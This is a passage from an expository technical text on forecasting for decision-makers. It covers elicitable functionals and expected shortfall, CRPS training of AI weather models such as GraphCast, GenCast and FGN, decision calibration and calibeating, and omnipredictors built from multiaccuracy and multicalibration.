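| $1 | $19 | 0.95 | 200 | $135 | $375 |

If the shops order the mean, the first loses more than four times as much as it has to, and the third nearly three times as much. Improving the model wouldn't help, because 65 is the correct mean.

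If the developer doesn't know the shops' contracts, the model can report a set of quantiles, say from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with each trained on its own piecewise linear score. A shop whose ideal level falls between two of these can use the nearest. The slope of the expected loss limits the shop's extra loss to at most u + m, times the difference in level, times the difference between the two quantiles. If u + m is $20 and the levels are at most 0.025 apart, the extra loss is at most 50 cents for each crate between the two quantiles. A shop that needs the 0.99-quantile is less well served, since the nearest reported quantile may be many crates too low.

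The CRPS is twice the sum of the piecewise linear scores over all quantile levels. This follows from an identity that Ehm and colleagues prove between scores for quantiles and scores for probabilities. Training a model on the CRPS therefore trains it for shops with every cost ratio, weighted equally, as well as for users with two actions. But the CRPS only averages the quantile scores, and a model that must compete under all of them at once has to meet the stricter standard of an omnipredictor.

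### Functionals that no score can elicit

Some quantities are not elicitable, and Osband also gave a simple test that can show this. If a functional has the same value t for two distributions, a consistent score must have its lowest expected value at t under both. The expected score under a mixture of the two is a weighted average of the expected scores under each, so it must also be lowest at t. A functional therefore fails the test if its value changes when distributions sharing that value are mixed. Variance fails because an outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 2 both have zero variance, but a fair coin toss between them has a variance of 1.

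A bank's value-at-risk is a quantile of its losses, such as the level that losses exceed only 2.5% of the time. Its expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in that worst 2.5% of cases, so it reflects how bad those cases are. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017) note in *Murphy Diagrams* that the Basel 3 rules on bank capital use expected shortfall, at the 2.5% level, instead of value-at-risk.

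Gneiting proved that expected shortfall is not elicitable. Suppose expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Portfolio A loses nothing 90% of the time, $2 million 5% of the time and $10 million 5% of the time. Portfolio B loses $4 million 90% of the time and $6 million otherwise. Both have an expected shortfall of $6 million. If a coin toss decides which one the bank holds, the worst 10% of cases consist of a 2.5% chance of losing $10 million, a 5% chance of losing $6 million and a 2.5% chance of losing $4 million. Expected shortfall is then $6.5 million, but an elicitable quantity would have stayed at $6 million.

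Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, found a way around this. They proved that, under mild conditions, expected shortfall is elicitable if the forecaster reports value-at-risk with it, which disproved a conjecture about what such pairs could achieve. Let v be the reported value-at-risk, e the reported expected shortfall, y the loss and τ the share of worst cases. Define

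$$M=v+\frac{\max(y-v,\,0)}{\tau}.$$

The average of M is lowest when v is the true value-at-risk, and that lowest average is exactly the expected shortfall. For portfolio A, v = 2 gives an average of 6, while v = 5 gives 7.5. With the right v, expected shortfall becomes the mean of something observable, and means are elicitable. When e is positive, one score that works is

$$S(v,e,y)=\ln e+\frac{M}{e}.$$

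For any v, the expected score is lowest when e equals the average of M. With that e, the expected score is 1 plus the logarithm of the average of M, which is lowest when v is the true value-at-risk. Ziegel and colleagues give the general family of scores. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that variance works the same way. It is the lowest possible expected squared error, reached when the report is the mean, so the mean and variance are elicitable as a pair. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) reaches the same result from the mean and the mean square, which are both elicitable and together determine the variance.

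The solution has a drawback for regulators, who can compare banks only on the pair (v, e). Suppose two banks hold portfolio A. One reports v = 5 and the correct e = 6, for an expected score of 3.04. The other reports an acceptable v = 2 and the wrong e = 7, for an expected score of 2.80. The second bank gets the better (lower) score even though its expected shortfall e, the number the rules use, is wrong.

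Users may also ask for the most likely value, or mode, but it can't always be scored consistently. Gneiting did not know whether the mode was elicitable; Fissler and Ziegel cite a later proof that it is not.

### Working out what an unlabeled forecast means

Users often receive forecasts without being told which functional they represent. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2019) presents a way to estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes. If the forecasts are 0.6-quantiles, outcomes should fall at or below them 60% of the time. This should also hold within any group of cases the forecaster could have identified in advance, such as those with a high forecast. The method estimates the quantile level that best fits these conditions and tests whether any level fits.

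Schmidt and colleagues applied it to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth one quarter ahead, for 176 quarters from 1969 to 2012. Forecasts made late in the preceding quarter were compatible with a constant 0.59-quantile, slightly above the median. Forecasts made around the middle of that quarter fitted a quantile level that rose with the forecast. By their estimates, a forecast of zero growth was about a 0.46-quantile and a forecast of 5% about a 0.67-quantile. Growth therefore had about a two-in-three chance of being lower than a 5% forecast, so someone who read that forecast as a median would have been too optimistic.

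They also examined six years of ECMWF rain forecasts for London using expectiles, which generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median. The 0.5-expectile is the mean. The fitted expectile level was about 0.46 for a forecast of 2 mm and 0.91 for 20 mm, so forecasts of heavy rain were well above the mean.

A user can correct for such a pattern but can't recover the forecaster's loss function from it, because every strictly consistent score for the mean leads to the same forecasts. Even the functional can be ambiguous. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, the same forecasts were both 0.40-quantiles and 0.35-expectiles. The method also assumes that the forecaster made good use of some body of information, and the tests can reject this assumption but never confirm it.

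### What AI weather models learned from two scores

Most of the first AI weather models to rival physics-based systems were trained on squared error. They therefore predicted something close to the mean of the possible weather, which can be unlike any weather that would actually occur. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 meters per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town is wrong about both towns half the time, so its expected squared error, summed over the towns, is 900. A forecast of 15 for both towns has an error of 450, so squared error favors it. But with that forecast, a user in either town who protects against winds above 25 never gets a warning, despite a 50% chance of a storm there.

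The supplement to *GraphCast* (2022), which describes Google DeepMind's weather model, has a section on "optimal blurring". *GenCast* shows that GraphCast's forecasts resemble the average of many possible forecasts and become blurrier further ahead. They also greatly underestimate wind speed. Averaging can cause this, because if the wind is equally likely to blow from the east or the west at the same speed, the average wind is zero.

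Newer models produce an ensemble, which is a set of different forecasts generated from random noise. The share of forecasts in which an event happens serves as its probability, so users can apply any threshold to any event. Several of these models train on the CRPS. With two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, a common version of the score is

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|.$$

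The first part penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread among the forecasts. In the storm example, always forecasting 15 for a town scores 15, while drawing each forecast at random from 0 and 30 scores 7.5 on average. Lower is better, so the score now favors the realistic forecasts over the blurred one.

This version has a flaw, because the score is zero whenever x₁ equals y, whatever x₂ is. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, fixed this for ECMWF's model by mixing in 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which gives less credit for spread. An earlier version trained on squared error lost fine detail as the forecast went further ahead, but the new one kept it. The new model scored 5% to 20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most upper-air measures, but worse in the stratosphere and on rain towards the end of the 15-day forecasts.

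Users care about their decisions rather than these scores. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* defines relative economic value as the saving a user makes by following a forecast instead of long-run frequencies, as a fraction of the saving from a perfect forecast. *GenCast* compares its model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on this measure. For extreme heat one day ahead, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 got 1.9 times as much value from GenCast as from ECMWF's ensemble. For tropical cyclones and a ratio of 0.01, GenCast's value was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% at three days and 106% at five. GenCast was not trained on the CRPS but is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic weather step by step, so these gains are evidence for good ensembles and not for a particular training score.

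FGN, which Alet and colleagues trained on the CRPS, is a better test of that score. It had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the targets they checked, by 6.5% on average. Its economic value was also higher for extreme wind, and for cyclone tracks at almost every cost-loss ratio where either model was useful. Its advantage on cyclones was largest at low ratios and for longer forecasts, which matter most for preparation. But for extreme heat, FGN only matched GenCast. The CRPS covers every temperature, and errors about very rare ones contribute little to it, so a better score may not help users who care only about extremes.

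Later systems have kept the CRPS. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) uses it because the error of an ensemble's average doesn't show whether its probabilities are right. *Swift* (2025) adds it to a model whose original training objective didn't account for forecast uncertainty. Single-number forecasts can still be useful if they have a track record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a statistical method to convert them into probability distributions, then compares models on the CRPS of those distributions.

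Some users need more than a perfect CRPS at every location. In the storm example, two separate models could each give their town the correct 50% chance. Treating their forecasts as independent would imply a 25% chance that the storm hits both towns, which cannot happen. An emergency service covering both towns needs the joint probability, as does a grid operator who depends on the total output of many wind farms. FGN's training scores each location separately, but a single set of 32 random numbers drives all the variation in each step of a global forecast, so the locations vary together. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on regional averages and 7.5% on regional maxima. Alet and colleagues attribute this to the model's design and point out that the training score does not guarantee it.

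## Require calibration that decisions can rest on

The third approach is to require calibration, so that users can treat the reported probabilities as true probabilities instead of keeping their own records and working out corrections. A good Brier score or CRPS doesn't guarantee that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefits to users as "no surprises" and "no regrets". Users get no surprises because their average loss is what they would have calculated from the reports. They have no regrets because someone with only a calibrated report can do no better than best respond to it.

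### Swap regret

Suppose a builder protects a site whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 30%, and later finds that it would have been cheaper to protect it on the other days too. The saving they missed is their swap regret, the extra loss compared with the best rule that replaces each action taken by some other fixed action. If a(p) is the best response to a report p, and σ is a replacement rule, swap regret is

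$$\max_\sigma\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(a(p),y)-\ell(\sigma(a(p)),y)].$$

Foster and Vohra proved in the 1990s that a model is calibrated exactly when no user who best responds to its reports has any swap regret. One direction, that calibration rules out swap regret, follows almost directly from the definition of calibration. Among the cases with report p, the outcome occurs in a fraction p, so any action b has average loss pℓ(b,1) + (1−p)ℓ(b,0). The user chose a(p) to minimize this quantity, so no other action does better in those cases. The same is true for every other report, so no rule for replacing actions can reduce the user's loss.

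One user is enough to prove the other direction. Suppose a user names a number, and their loss is the squared difference between that number and the outcome. Their best response to a report p is to name p. If the outcome occurs in a fraction q of the cases where the report is p, naming q instead would lower their average loss in those cases by (p − q)². This user therefore has swap regret unless every report is calibrated.

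Other users may have no swap regret even when some reports are badly wrong. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) imagine a user with a threshold of 0.5 and a forecaster whose reports of 0.7 come true only 20% of the time. If other reports above 0.5 come true often enough to offset this, the user can't gain by replacing "protect" with "go without" every time, but would gain by doing so only on the 0.7 days. Foster and Hart therefore let the user choose a new action for each report. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) explains that this finer regret equals what the user would gain from recalibrating the model, which means replacing each report with the frequency observed after it.

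### Too many possible reports

A model is fully calibrated if, among cases given the same list of probabilities, each class occurs at its listed rate. A developer can check this for a yes/no forecast rounded to the nearest 10%, because the forecast can take only 11 values and each can be compared with past outcomes. But a model that divides its probability among seven skin conditions in steps of 10% has 8,008 possible reports, and one with 1,000 classes has about 3 × 10²³. Most lists would appear once or never, so the developer could not check them against outcomes.

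Developers usually accept weaker forms of calibration. Confidence calibration covers only the probability of the most likely class, and classwise calibration covers each class separately. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed which users each one protects. Confidence calibration is enough for someone who either names a class, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, or declines to answer, with a fixed loss.

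Confidence calibration checks only the probability of the most likely class, so it can miss errors that matter to a doctor worried about melanoma. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 60% chance of a harmless mole, 35% of a harmless wart and 5% of melanoma, when the true frequencies in the group are 60%, 5% and 35%. The model passes because its top probability is right, but a doctor who would take a biopsy at any risk above 10% would send these patients home. Classwise calibration would catch this error, but it protects only users whose decisions depend on one class at a time.

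### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues propose calibrating a model only as far as users' decisions can detect its failure. Start with a set of users, each with a loss function ℓ. Let δ be the best-response rule of any user in the set, and let ŷ be an imaginary outcome drawn from the model's own probabilities. The model is decision calibrated for the set if, for every ℓ and every δ with the same available actions,

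$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(p(x)),\hat y)]=\mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(p(x)),y)].$$

The left side is the loss a user would expect from the reports alone, and the right side is the loss they actually suffer.

This gives users two guarantees. First, when δ is a user's own rule, the equation lets them estimate their average loss correctly before seeing any outcomes, which matters to a hospital that may never learn what happened to some of its patients. Second, no user would do better by borrowing another user's rule. A user's own rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss for them in every case, so their expected loss under it can't be higher than under the borrowed rule. Expected loss equals actual loss for both rules, so their actual loss can't be higher either.

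If the set contains every possible user, decision calibration is the same as full calibration and just as hard to achieve. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit it to users with at most K actions. Such a user's best responses divide the possible reports into at most K regions with straight boundaries. With a yes/no outcome and two actions, the boundary is the user's threshold. The developer then only has to check that reports and outcomes agree on average within each region, for every such division. The number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes.

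This saves data only because the developer also accepts a small error, ε. With no tolerance, a yes/no model that satisfied every two-action user would have to be fully calibrated. For example, the cases with reports between 0.30 and 0.31 are those above 0.30 minus those above 0.31, so an error in that band would leave a nonzero total error above at least one of the two thresholds. With a tolerance, small errors at many reports can cancel out within a region.

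Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm for repairing a finished model:

1. Search for the division into K regions in which reports and outcomes differ most in total.
2. In each region, calculate the average outcome minus the average report, class by class.
3. Add this difference to every report in the region, and adjust any report that is no longer a valid set of probabilities.
4. Repeat until no division has a total difference above ε.

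Each round lowers the model's squared error, so the process stops after a number of rounds at most proportional to K/ε². The first step is the hardest. Zhao and colleagues blur the boundaries between regions so that they can search by gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, point out that measuring decision calibration can take time exponential in the number of classes, even for users who have only two actions to choose from.

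Zhao and colleagues tested the repair on a neural network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. They first considered a hospital deciding whether to treat each patient. Before the repair, the hospital's actual losses were generally much higher than the losses expected from the network's reports. Afterwards, the two almost matched.

They then simulated 500 users with three actions each, drawing every loss at random from a normal distribution. About five rounds of recalibration reduced both the average and the largest gap between expected and actual loss, by more than Dirichlet calibration, an existing method, did. The users' losses fell only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points and squared error fell by 0.010.

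The experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, used 40,000 images for the repair and 10,000 for testing. With all 1,000 classes, the gap still shrank, but by less, and the method needed more rounds and overfit more easily. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average.

Users mainly gained more accurate estimates of their losses, and their decisions improved only a little. A randomly generated user may weigh confusing two harmless conditions as heavily as missing a melanoma, so the benefit to a real clinic could be quite different. Zhao and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies to a hospital's average over its patients, not to individual patients.

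### How much can miscalibration cost?

Expected calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, but not how much users lose by acting on them. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines calibration decision loss as the most that any user could gain from recalibration, among all users with losses between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

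In Hu and Wu's example, half of the reports are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the event occurs after 20% of the 0.4 reports and 80% of the 0.6 reports. The expected calibration error is 0.2. The table shows what three users would gain if the reports were corrected to 0.2 and 0.8. The first two users can pay for protection or risk losing 1. The third either answers "wet" or "dry" and loses 1 if wrong, or declines to answer and loses 0.39.

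| User | Actions at 0.4 and 0.6 | Actions after recalibration | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection costs 0.5 | go without, protect | go without, protect | 0 |
| Protection costs 0.3 | protect, protect | go without, protect | 0.05 |
| Can decline for 0.39 | decline, decline | "dry", "wet" | 0.19 |

Hu and Wu illustrate how expected calibration error can overstate the harm with the user whose threshold is 0.5. The third user, however, loses almost the full 0.2. If the loss from declining were just under 0.4, the gain would be just under 0.2. No user with losses between 0 and 1 could gain more than 0.2, so the two measures are equal in this example.

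Expected calibration error and calibration decision loss differ more when the errors affect different users. Suppose a model's reports are spread evenly over 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and each is 0.1 away from the observed frequency. The expected calibration error is 0.1. But a user with two actions is affected only by reports within 0.1 of their threshold, and loses little from most of those, so no such user can lose more than 0.02 on average. Hu and Wu prove that the worst loss for users with any number of actions is at most twice the worst loss for users with two actions, so calibration decision loss here is at most 0.04.

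Calibration decision loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice the expected calibration error. The upper bound holds because if a prediction is off by e, the expected loss calculated from it is off by at most e for any action. The chosen action can therefore look better than it is by up to e, and the best action can look worse than it is by up to e, so the user's choice is at most 2e worse than the best one.

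### Measuring the loss from a sample

A developer can't estimate calibration decision loss from a finite sample of reports and outcomes. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, consider a perfectly calibrated model whose reports are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, every report is different and has only one outcome, so the observed frequency for each report is 0 or 1. A user with squared loss would seem to gain at least 1/9 from recalibration, though the true gain is zero. More data doesn't help, because each new case brings a new report.

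Bairaktari and colleagues prove that if a measure limits the swap regret of every user who best responds to the exact report, then for at least one calibrated model the measure does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

One way around this is to compare users' losses only with those under a limited family of remappings, which are rules that change each report into another. Gopalan and colleagues show that the loss becomes measurable if the remappings must be monotone, meaning that they never reverse the order of two reports, but not if they must only be smooth. They also prove that isotonic regression, a common repair method that fits a monotone remapping to past outcomes, finds a single remapping that does nearly as well as the best monotone one for every bounded proper score.

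A monotone remapping can't repair reports that are in the wrong order, as when it rains more often after a report of 0.6 than after 0.7. It seems able to correct general over- or underconfidence, although Bairaktari and colleagues suggest otherwise. In Hu and Wu's example, moving 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8 corrects underconfidence and keeps the order.

Bairaktari and colleagues prefer to change how users respond. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, rounds each report up or down at random to a neighboring multiple of 1/m, so that the average stays the same. Many cases then share each rounded report, so the developer can compare it with how often the outcome occurred in those cases. Increasing m preserves more detail but eventually leaves too few cases at each multiple, so the method picks m to make the measured loss roughly equal to the spacing 1/m.

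Users have to round their reports in the same way before choosing an action, and their swap regret is then at most twice the measured loss plus 2/m. For example, if the measured loss is 0.01 and the spacing is 1/128, no user with losses between 0 and 1 has swap regret above 0.036. The developer can estimate the measure with an error that shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of cases. In most experimental settings, the measure varied less from sample to sample than other measures did. It also tracked swap regret when the best remapping was not monotone, unlike a measure designed for monotone remappings.

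### Telling users how well they will do

Some users don't best respond to predictions. A clinic may follow a fixed protocol, or an insurer may use a formula that nobody has checked against its costs. Hegazy and colleagues propose utility calibration, which aims to give such users an accurate estimate of their results even when their decisions are poor.

The user supplies a utility function that accounts for how they act on the model's probabilities, then uses those probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each case. The developer groups cases into intervals of expected utility and compares the average expected and actual utility in each. The error is the largest difference over all possible intervals, after weighting each difference by the interval's share of cases. A clinic could check, for instance, whether the patients for whom it expects good results do well. Decision calibration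 guarantees only that the clinic's estimate is right on average over all patients.

Because expected utility is a single number, this check remains manageable with many classes. It also helps a user who accepts a case only if its expected utility is above some cut-off, and whose loss from a wrong choice is the distance between the actual utility and the cut-off. Hegazy and colleagues prove that no monotone remapping of the expected utilities could reduce this user's average loss by more than twice the utility calibration error.

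But a user can receive perfectly accurate estimates of their loss and still decide badly. Someone who pays 0.3 for protection every day, whatever the forecast, knows exactly what they will lose. Every model is utility calibrated for this person, including one whose reports are random. They may change their policy after seeing the estimate, but utility calibration for the old policy doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for a new one.

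### Calibrated but uninformative

Critics usually object that calibration doesn't make a model informative, as the earlier base-rate forecaster showed. That forecaster is also decision calibrated for every user, with no swap regret and zero calibration decision loss. Zhao and colleagues ensure that their repair doesn't increase squared error, apart from sampling error. The repair therefore can't turn an informative model into a base-rate forecaster, but it may leave a poor model poor.

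Foster and Hart offer a stronger reply, based on a well-known split of the Brier score into calibration and refinement. Calibration is the average squared gap between reports and observed frequencies. Refinement is the score that would remain after recalibration, and it is lower when the reports separate likely cases from unlikely ones. The earlier model with an expected calibration error of 0.05, which reported 0.3 on half the days and 0.8 on the rest, has a Brier score of 0.205, of which 0.005 is calibration and 0.2 is refinement.

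A forecaster "calibeats" a reference forecaster if its Brier score is no worse than the refinement part of the reference's score. It then corrects the reference's miscalibration without losing the information in the reference's forecasts. One simple method is to forecast the fraction of rainy days among all past days on which the reference made the same forecast as today.

A forecaster that calibeats another under the Brier score can still leave some users worse off. In Foster and Hart's example, forecaster B reports 0.2 on five days, one of them wet, and 0.8 on five days, four of them wet. Over the same ten days, forecaster C correctly reports 1 on two days and 0 on two others, and reports 0.5 on the remaining six, three of them wet. Both are perfectly calibrated. C has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, and so calibeats B, but B is better under the spherical score. In the rain example,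 a user who pays 0.1 for protection loses an average of 0.08 a day with C and 0.10 with B, while a user who pays 0.5 loses 0.40 with C and 0.35 with B.

Proper calibeating means calibeating the reference under every bounded proper score at once. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can achieve this by being calibrated within every combination of its own report and the reference's. C does not meet this condition because all three days on which B reported 0.2 and C reported 0.5 were dry. The two reports together determine the weather on all ten days. Someone who had learned which weather each combination indicated would never be wrong, and with that knowledge the user who pays 0.5 would lose only 0.25 a day.

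Foster and Hart call this stronger condition complete calibeating. They prove that it holds exactly when no user with bounded losses has any regret or could gain by also consulting the reference. They also show how to come as close to it as desired in the long run, whatever the outcomes, by running a separate calibration procedure for each report the reference can give. This requires having the reference's report before making each forecast, and the outcome before making the next.

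The base-rate forecaster would fail to calibeat any reference whose reports distinguish wet days from dry ones. The strength of the guarantee from complete calibeating therefore depends on the reference. If the reference gives the same report every day, complete calibeating requires only ordinary calibration. A developer can use several references, but each one multiplies the number of possible combinations of reports, and the procedure needs enough past cases to learn which outcomes tend to follow each combination.

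## Compete under every loss function at once

The fourth approach is to train one model whose predictions serve each user nearly as well as a simpler predictor chosen for that user alone. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach with a medical example, in which future treatments may have costs and benefits that nobody can foresee when training the model.

Let 𝓛 be a family of loss functions, and let H be a benchmark class, here a set of rules h that choose an action directly from the inputs x. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for 𝓛 and H, with tolerance ε, if for every loss function ℓ in 𝓛

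$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a_\ell(p(x)),y)]\le \min_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),y)]+\varepsilon.$$

On the left, every user gets the same predictor p. Only the best response a_ℓ differs, and each user can compute it from the prediction and their own loss function, without data or further training. On the right, the rule h can differ for each loss function. If the benchmark class consists of predictors instead of rules, users best respond to those as well.

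The true probabilities satisfy this condition with ε = 0 for any benchmark class. If the class contained every possible rule, little else would satisfy it, as the earlier bounds from Gibbs and Tibshirani imply. With a limited class, such as linear predictors or small decision trees, a developer can meet the condition with far less data. The true probabilities don't have to belong to the class or vary smoothly with the inputs.

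### Why training on one score can fall short

Gibbs and Tibshirani illustrate the problem with an input x that takes only three values. The benchmark class contains the linear predictors, whose reports lie on a straight line when plotted against x. The table shows the best line for users with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.75, and its last column shows the line with the best Brier score.

| x | Share of cases | True chance of rain | Best line for threshold 0.35 | Best line for threshold 0.75 | Best line for Brier score |
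|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.3 | below 0.35 | above 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.45 | 60% | 0.9 | above 0.35 | above 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0.4 | above 0.35 | below 0.75 | 0.58 |

The first user should protect at the two higher values of x, and a rising line leads them to do so. The second should protect only at the middle value, but no straight line is above 0.75 there and below 0.75 at both ends. The best compromise for the second user is a falling line, which also leads them to protect at x = 0.05. The first user needs a report below 0.35 at that point and the second needs one above 0.75, so no single line is best for both.

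Training on the Brier score resolves the conflict poorly. The second user would protect only at x = 0.05, where rain is least likely. Their average loss from mistakes, L_c, would be 0.218, compared with 0.128 for the best line and 0.173 for never protecting. More data would not help, because this line already has the best Brier score any line can achieve.

A predictor outside the class can work well for both users. For example, it could predict 0.9 at the middle value and 0.375 at the other two. Every user who chooses between paying for protection and risking a loss of 1 would then lose at most 0.0075 more than they would with their own best line, and the user with a threshold of 0.75 would lose 0.045 less. This predictor is an omnipredictor for these users with a tolerance of 0.0075, even though two of its three predictions are wrong.

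Recalibrating the Brier-trained line would also work here, since each value of x has its own report. But recalibration fails in Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues' two-input example, where the true probability is x₁/(x₁+x₂). A user with a threshold of 0.5 should protect when x₁ exceeds x₂, and one with a threshold of 0.25 should protect when 3x₁ exceeds x₂. A linear predictor can match either boundary exactly, but all the boundaries of any one linear predictor are parallel, so no single one can match both. Remapping its reports can't rotate the boundaries.

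### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Omnipredictors can be built from two conditions that a developer can check. Let G be a collection of weightings g, each of which assigns a number to every case. A weighting of 1 for the members of a group and 0 for everyone else picks out that group. A predictor is multiaccurate for G if

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)(y-p(x))]=0\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in } G,$$

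so that its errors cancel out under every weighting. It is multicalibrated if they also cancel among the cases that receive any given report:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)(y-p(x))\mid p(x)]=0\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in } G.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a fairness condition, to stop a model from being calibrated overall but wrong about particular groups.

Neither multiaccuracy nor calibration is enough alone. The Brier-trained line in the three-point example is multiaccurate for the weightings g(x) = 1 and g(x) = x, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the inputs, but it is badly calibrated. Predicting the base rate of 0.69 every time is perfectly calibrated but not multiaccurate for g(x) = x.

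Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, prove that the two conditions together give an omnipredictor. For each case, imagine drawing an outcome ỹ that is 1 with the reported probability p(x). Then for any loss function ℓ in the family and any benchmark rule h,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(a_\ell(p(x)),y)]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell(a_\ell(p(x)),\tilde y)]\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),\tilde y)]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

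The inequality in the middle holds because the reports are the true probabilities of the imaginary outcomes, so no rule can beat a best response to them. The first step follows from calibration, which makes users' actual losses match those they would calculate from the reports. The last step needs multiaccuracy, because replacing imaginary outcomes with real ones changes the benchmark rule's loss by

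$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(h(x),1)-\ell(h(x),0))\,(y-p(x))\big].$$

This is zero if p is multiaccurate for the weighting in the inner brackets. For a user who either pays c for protection or risks losing 1, that weighting, apart from a constant, picks out the cases the benchmark leaves unprotected. The developer therefore needs the average prediction in each such group to match the outcome's frequency there.

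The tolerance ε is at most the largest multiaccuracy error plus the expected calibration error. The predictor that reports 0.9 and 0.375 has no calibration error. Its largest multiaccuracy error comes from the cases with x = 0.05, which make up 10% of the total and get reports that are 0.075 too high. That error is 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.0075, which equals the tolerance found above.

The original proof by Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues used multicalibration, with the benchmark rules as the weightings. Among cases with the same report, a rule h is then uncorrelated with the outcome, so its average action is about the same on wet days as on dry ones. If the loss is a convex function of a numerical action, replacing h's varying actions with their average does not increase the loss. The rule therefore does no better in these cases than a fixed action, and the best fixed action is the best response to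 the report. This argument does not work for non-convex losses, and Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues show that the result can also fail for such losses.

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues show that for the losses used in linear and logistic regression, the weighting in the brackets is just −h(x), so the weaker conditions of calibration and multiaccuracy for the benchmark functions are enough.

### Repairing violations one at a time

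One family of algorithms starts with any predictor and corrects it until both conditions hold. The version by Gopalan, Hu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Search for a weighting g under which the errors y − p(x) fail to cancel by more than the tolerance.
2. Add a small multiple of g(x) to each report, and move any report that falls outside the range from 0 to 1 back to its edge.
3. When the search finds no more violations, recalibrate the model.
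4. If recalibration has upset multiaccuracy, start again.

The search can use any learning algorithm that reliably finds a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever a good one exists, so it doesn't have to check every weighting.

Each repair brings the reports closer to the true probabilities, so the process has to end. If g lies between −1 and 1 and the average of g(x)(y − p(x)) is σ, then adding σg(x) to the reports gives

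$$\mathbb{E}[(p^*-p-\sigma g)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(p^*-p)^2]-2\sigma^2+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]\le\mathbb{E}[(p^*-p)^2]-\sigma^2.$$

Recalibration also reduces the squared gap, apart from sampling error. The squared gap starts at no more than 1, so if each repair corrects a σ of at least 0.05, there can be at most 400 repairs. Multicalibration generally takes more repairs because the developer must search separately among the cases with each report.

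### A game against the users who are losing most

Calibration and multiaccuracy are sufficient for omniprediction but not necessary, so a method that enforces them may do more than users need. A second family of algorithms, including those in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, works on users' losses directly. These algorithms treat training as a game in which one player puts weight on the users with the most regret and the other chooses predictions to suit those users.

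Gibbs and Tibshirani give a version that relies on the earlier result that every proper score is an average over users with different thresholds:

1. Choose a grid of thresholds and use part of the data to find the best benchmark predictor for each one.
2. Give every threshold the same weight.
3. For the next training case, find a report for which the weighted average of users' regrets against their own benchmarks will be zero or less, whatever the outcome. If no single report will do, choose at random between two neighboring ones.
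4. Observe the outcome. Raise the weight of each threshold whose user did worse than their benchmark and lower the weight of those who did better.
5. Repeat for all the training cases. To make a forecast for a new case, pick one of these rounds at random and use its weights.

In the three-point example, suppose x = 0.05 and the game includes only the users with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.75. Under their benchmarks, the first user does not protect and the second does. The table gives the weighted average regret for three possible reports.

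| Report | Equal weights, dry | Equal weights, wet | 80% weight on first user, dry | 80% weight on first user, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.375 | 0.125 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.175 | −0.325 | 0.28 | −0.52 |

With equal weights, a report of 0.5 beats the benchmarks whether or not it rains. With 80% of the weight on the first user, any single report does worse than the benchmarks either when it rains or when it doesn't. But reporting 0.5 a quarter of the time and 0.2 otherwise gives an expected regret of −0.08 in both cases.

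If the forecaster knew the chance of rain, reporting it would give every user an expected regret of zero or less. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that the forecaster can achieve the same bound without knowing the chance, by drawing its report at random from a suitable distribution.

### Merging predictors without randomization

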